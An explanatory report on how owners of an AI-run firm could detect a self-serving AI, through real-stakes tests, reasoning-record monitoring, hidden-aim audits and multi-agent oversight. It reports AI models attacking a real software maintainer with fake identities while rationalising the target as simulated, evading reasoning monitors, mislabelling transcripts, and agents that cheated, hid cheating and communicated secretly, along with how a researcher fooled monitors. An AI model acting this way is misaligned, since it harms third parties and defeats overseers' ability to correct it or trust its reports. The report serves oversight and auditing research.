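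An owner who had seen only the first of two September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra would have been too confident in the model. In the first, OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the second, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The tests were different, so both results can be right.

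OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Forkast reports that Apollo Research also tested the model and found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to extracts that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published in November.

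AISI's investigation of an incident from July 2026 suggests that an owner may not be able to solve this by telling the AI that a choice is real. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) explains that AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attack did not succeed.

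In October, AISI published the results of replaying the scenario. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway, justifying it by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never wrongly concluded that a target was real.

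Believing it is in a test can therefore make an AI behave worse as well as better, so a bad result isn't conclusive either. An AI that refused to close a branch might have decided that the branch was imaginary. But the AISI investigation covered only cybersecurity tests, and the model's written reasoning may not show what drove its actions. Other models also behaved differently in a parallel analysis by Anthropic, where Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

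The owners can avoid part of the problem by making every test real. If the AI chooses the outside manager's depot, the firm should build it, and if the AI agrees to sell a division, the firm should sell it on the stated terms. The AI then gives up actual control each time it behaves well. However, a patient AI might give up 20 depots to keep control of a firm that will be worth hundreds of millions.

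### Decisions that nobody designed

Choices that arise in ordinary business give an AI less reason to suspect a test, and the stakes can be larger than owners would risk on an experiment. For example, a competitor may offer to buy a division, or a court may award damages. A wary AI might treat these as tests too, but if that makes it behave well, the owners benefit for as long as it is unsure.

The owners need a record of these decisions that doesn't depend on the AI. If every offer for a division goes only to the AI, it can decline the good ones before anyone else sees them. Brokers, lawyers and large shareholders should also send offers to a director, who can write down what a steward ought to do before finding out what the AI did. Without that record, a suspicious owner could look back over ten years and remember only the decisions that fit the suspicion.

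Most natural decisions will be too messy to use. Blanchard and colleagues kept 11 of their 110 companies, and a single firm might have only one or two clean cases a year. A regulator could collect cases from many firms that use the same model, although the model may make the same mistakes in all of them.

The most informative case would probably be an offer for the whole firm from a buyer who planned to replace the AI. A self-serving AI might give up depots and branches to earn the owners' trust, but that trust would be no use to it once it lost the firm. It would therefore have a strong reason to resist the sale, while an AI that served the owners would recommend selling if the price was high enough.

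## Examining the AI's reasoning and internal workings

An AI built on a language model often works through a problem in writing before it acts, and the firm can keep that writing. If the AI advised against selling the whole firm, the owners could read how it reached that advice. Researchers can also inspect the model's training and its internal activity. Nobody could examine Jensen's oil executives this way, so economists had to infer their motives from what they did.

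The clearest warning would be a difference between the reasons the AI gives the board and the reasons in its working record. For example, it might tell the board in May that it needs $8m for a warehouse, when its notes from April describe the warehouse as a way to use up cash before a payout in June.

A plan that treats payouts as a cost to minimise would also be worrying, but the owners should read it closely, because an AI that served them faithfully would call an early payout expensive too. Such an AI would be referring to the owners' losses, and it would stop looking for alternatives once they had decided.

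Suppose a careful reader would find a clear contradiction in the records of 25% of self-serving AIs and 1% of AIs that serve their owners. If the reader initially puts the chance that an AI is self-serving at 5%, finding a contradiction raises it to 57% (a likelihood ratio of 25), and finding none lowers it only to 3.8%.

### Reading the working record

An AI that runs 40 branches would write far more than any director could read. Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web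 addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The owners could also have one model scan the AI's reasoning for passages about payouts, the board or the AI's replacement, and a second model compare those passages with what the AI told the board at the time. A person would then read the contradictions. Motives are harder to search for than web addresses, so someone should also read a random sample of what the scan did not flag.

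The second model should come from a different developer, since a copy of the AI might share its aims. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, some models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. The owners should also keep the records where the AI can't edit them.

An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, suggests that it is worth monitoring an AI's plans as well as its actions. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

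### Motives missing from the record

An AI's written reasoning is less useful as evidence if the AI can keep its plans out of it. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes this result, and Mowshowitz, who wrote it, expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters. Monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

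Training can make the problem worse. If a developer scores a model's reasoning as well as its answers, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot". Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. An AI penalised for writing about withholding dividends might stop writing about it but still withhold them.

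An AI can also rationalise, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it treated real targets as simulated. An AI running a firm might conclude, year after year, that its owners would prefer to wait for payouts. It would give the board the same reasons it wrote in its notes, so comparing the two would reveal no contradictions.

The owners can still check whether the AI's mistakes all favour keeping the money. If 12 of its cash forecasts were wrong, and errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance that all 12 would favour keeping the money is 1 in 4,096. A loyal but pessimistic AI could produce the same pattern by always expecting customers to pay late. But it should also be pessimistic about new projects, which would be a reason to pay money out. If it is optimistic about projects, the pattern is harder to explain as general pessimism.

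### Finding an aim that someone planted

The owners can also question the AI directly. To test whether questioning and other methods work, researchers train a model to have a secret aim and ask auditors to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. It contrasts this with another 2025 exercise, in which auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

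People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator examined one model at a time and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

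The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary chat. It did best, at 58.0%, when a second AI wrote many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A model trained to hide something in conversation may reveal it when continuing plain text. When the investigator had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with chat, partly because it often didn't try to write any.

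Another method has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. If the example firm's AI kept inventing messages from auditors, the owners should check whether it treats auditors differently from other people.

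### Searching the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can look for the source of an AI's aim. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it, so an auditor searching for the right subject would have had thousands of relevant texts to find.

An auditor examining an AI that runs a firm should first ask how its training scored payouts to owners. If no training exercise allowed a dividend, as in the CEO-Bench simulation, the AI could not practise paying one. The auditor should then read the exercises in which somebody asked for money back, and check whether the AI scored better by paying or by finding a reason not to.

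Training data shows what the developer rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned. There may be no document describing an aim that nobody intended. Investigators can therefore use training data to find questions to put to the model, but finding nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the model's aims are harmless.

### Looking at internal activity

Interpretability research tries to link a model's internal activity to concepts people understand. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept.

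An auditor could record the activations of the example firm's AI as it answers a request for a dividend, list the strongest features, and repeat the exercise with a routine supplier payment. If features related to concealment were active only for the dividend, the auditor would have a reason to investigate but not proof of concealment, because the same features might be active in an honest AI applying a rule against it. The auditor would still need to check what the AI did.

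In AuditBench, these features helped the investigator find one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 through chat. But two of the methods that only prompted the model found it in 15 of 16. In another case, the features pointed to programming contests, a good clue because the model faked its solutions to coding problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

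An auditor can also change a model's activations. The researchers measured the difference in activations between honest and dishonest answers, then added it to push a model towards honesty. This lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misconduct they had not committed, and the investigator followed these false leads. Owners should therefore be wary of a confession obtained this way unless the firm's records support it.

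### How much an audit should change suspicion

Success in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession, the success rate averaged 22.2% across methods, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results don't establish how often an auditor would accuse an innocent one. If we assume a false alarm rate of 10%, an owner who starts with a 5% suspicion should end up here:

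| Audit | Chance of finding a hidden aim | Suspicion if it finds one | Suspicion if it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 16% | 3.6% |
| Best method, all models | 58.0% | 23% | 2.4% |
| Average of methods, hardest models | 22.2% | 10% | 4.4% |

The true rates for an AI running a firm could be higher or lower. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 and might make better investigators, but they might also be better at hiding their aims than Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training, because the short round of extra training that plants them changes a small, recognisable part of the model.

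There is also no agreed way to check an audit of a real model, because nobody knows in advance what the audit should find. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a developer's tests, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its aims or only taught it to pass the tests.

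### Ends that no single agent holds

An audit of one model can also miss an aim that exists only in the combined decisions of several agents. Suppose the example firm has run out of good projects and its owners ask for the year's $20m. A treasury agent keeps 40% for late payments, a maintenance agent keeps 40% of what remains for repairs, and a legal agent keeps 40% of the rest for possible claims. The owners receive $4.3m. An auditor who read every agent's record would find only sensible precautions, with no mention of a wish to keep the owners' money.

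The owners could cap one reserve and watch the others. If they cut the treasury agent's reserve by $3m and the other two soon grew by a total of about $3m without any new repairs or claims, the group would be behaving as though it had a target for total cash. If the $3m went to the owners instead, the agents had probably each been too cautious in setting their own reserves.

There is good evidence that a group can behave worse than its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a business proposal on a problem that had led a real company into trouble with US regulators, such as raising a regional bank's profits. In the other two, they wrote software, including a program for choosing which hospital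 patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

The teams met the business goals better than single agents but followed the developer's standards of conduct less closely. On a seven-point scale for conduct, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused more often, and each refusal earned a perfect conduct score, but they still led by 2.27 points when the researchers left out refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the single agents higher.

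The teams' messages suggest why. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem lost sight of the rules that applied to the whole. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Adding a reviewer was not enough to close the gap. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model behaves this way. The teams were also pursuing a client's goal, so this was not self-serving accumulation. But agents running a firm could lose sight of an instruction to pay the owners in the same way, and they might stop messaging an agent that objected to withholding money.

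In an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents came closer to pursuing their own ends as a group, though commentators disagree about what it showed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and chose leaders. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that they communicated secretly on message boards, hacked outside databases and covered up cheating.

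The definition of an AI's "own ends" used here doesn't depend on volition, so owners don't have to settle that argument. The agents' message boards are a more practical concern. Owners should keep the messages between agents as well as each agent's reasoning, and look for agents that suddenly stop receiving messages.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

Outside reviewers have had difficulty ruling out hidden aims even with a developer's help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment (aims or conduct that the developer did not intend) across most situations. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately used bad training, an examination of the models' actual training, and tests of the finished models. The report acknowledges that the models may recognise tests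 more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular circumstances and be hard to find. An AI that behaved well until it controlled a large surplus would be an example.

In October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public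 version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An AI's limited capabilities should not reassure an owner much, because delaying a dividend takes far less ability than causing a catastrophe. A model that earns 20% a year would presumably be capable enough to delay one.

METR has had better access to Anthropic's information on other occasions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received unredacted drafts and written answers, and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used extensive private data on a different question, whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning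 threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive "employee-like access". The company says evaluators should own no shares in the developer they assess. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide how much access to give, and that the arrangement is far less independent than what is required of bank examiners. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from a related METR report on the pace of its research, which made the conclusions hard for others to check.

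### What an owner who rents the model can see

An owner who rents a model would normally see much less than METR did. The owner could keep everything that passes through the firm's own systems, including instructions, payments, the AI's notes and messages between agents. The developer would decide whether to supply the model's full reasoning or only a summary, and would probably not share the model's training data or activations. The best questioning method in AuditBench might be unavailable because it works outside the chat format, which a commercial service may not allow. The owner would then have to question the model through chat, which succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

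Before signing a contract, the owners should ask for the full reasoning records, or for the right to have an outside reviewer read them at the developer's offices. They should also ask how the developer scored payouts during training. A single firm may have too little bargaining power to get this, but a regulator could require it for every firm that uses the model.

The owners could instead run an open model on their own computers, which would let an auditor record its activations. This could be expensive if the open model were less capable. If it earned 18% a year instead of 20%, the example firm would have $523m after ten years instead of $619m, a difference of $96m. The expected loss from a possible hoarder is $29m, so even if inspection removed all doubt about the AI's aims, an owner who was indifferent to risk should switch only if the open model could earn at least about 19.4%.

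A developer's audit covers the model as customers receive it, before it has worked in one firm for years. If the AI's aims changed during that time, the evidence might be in notes and messages that only the owners hold. The owners should give these to any outside reviewer, who could then test the model with and without the firm's ten years of notes.
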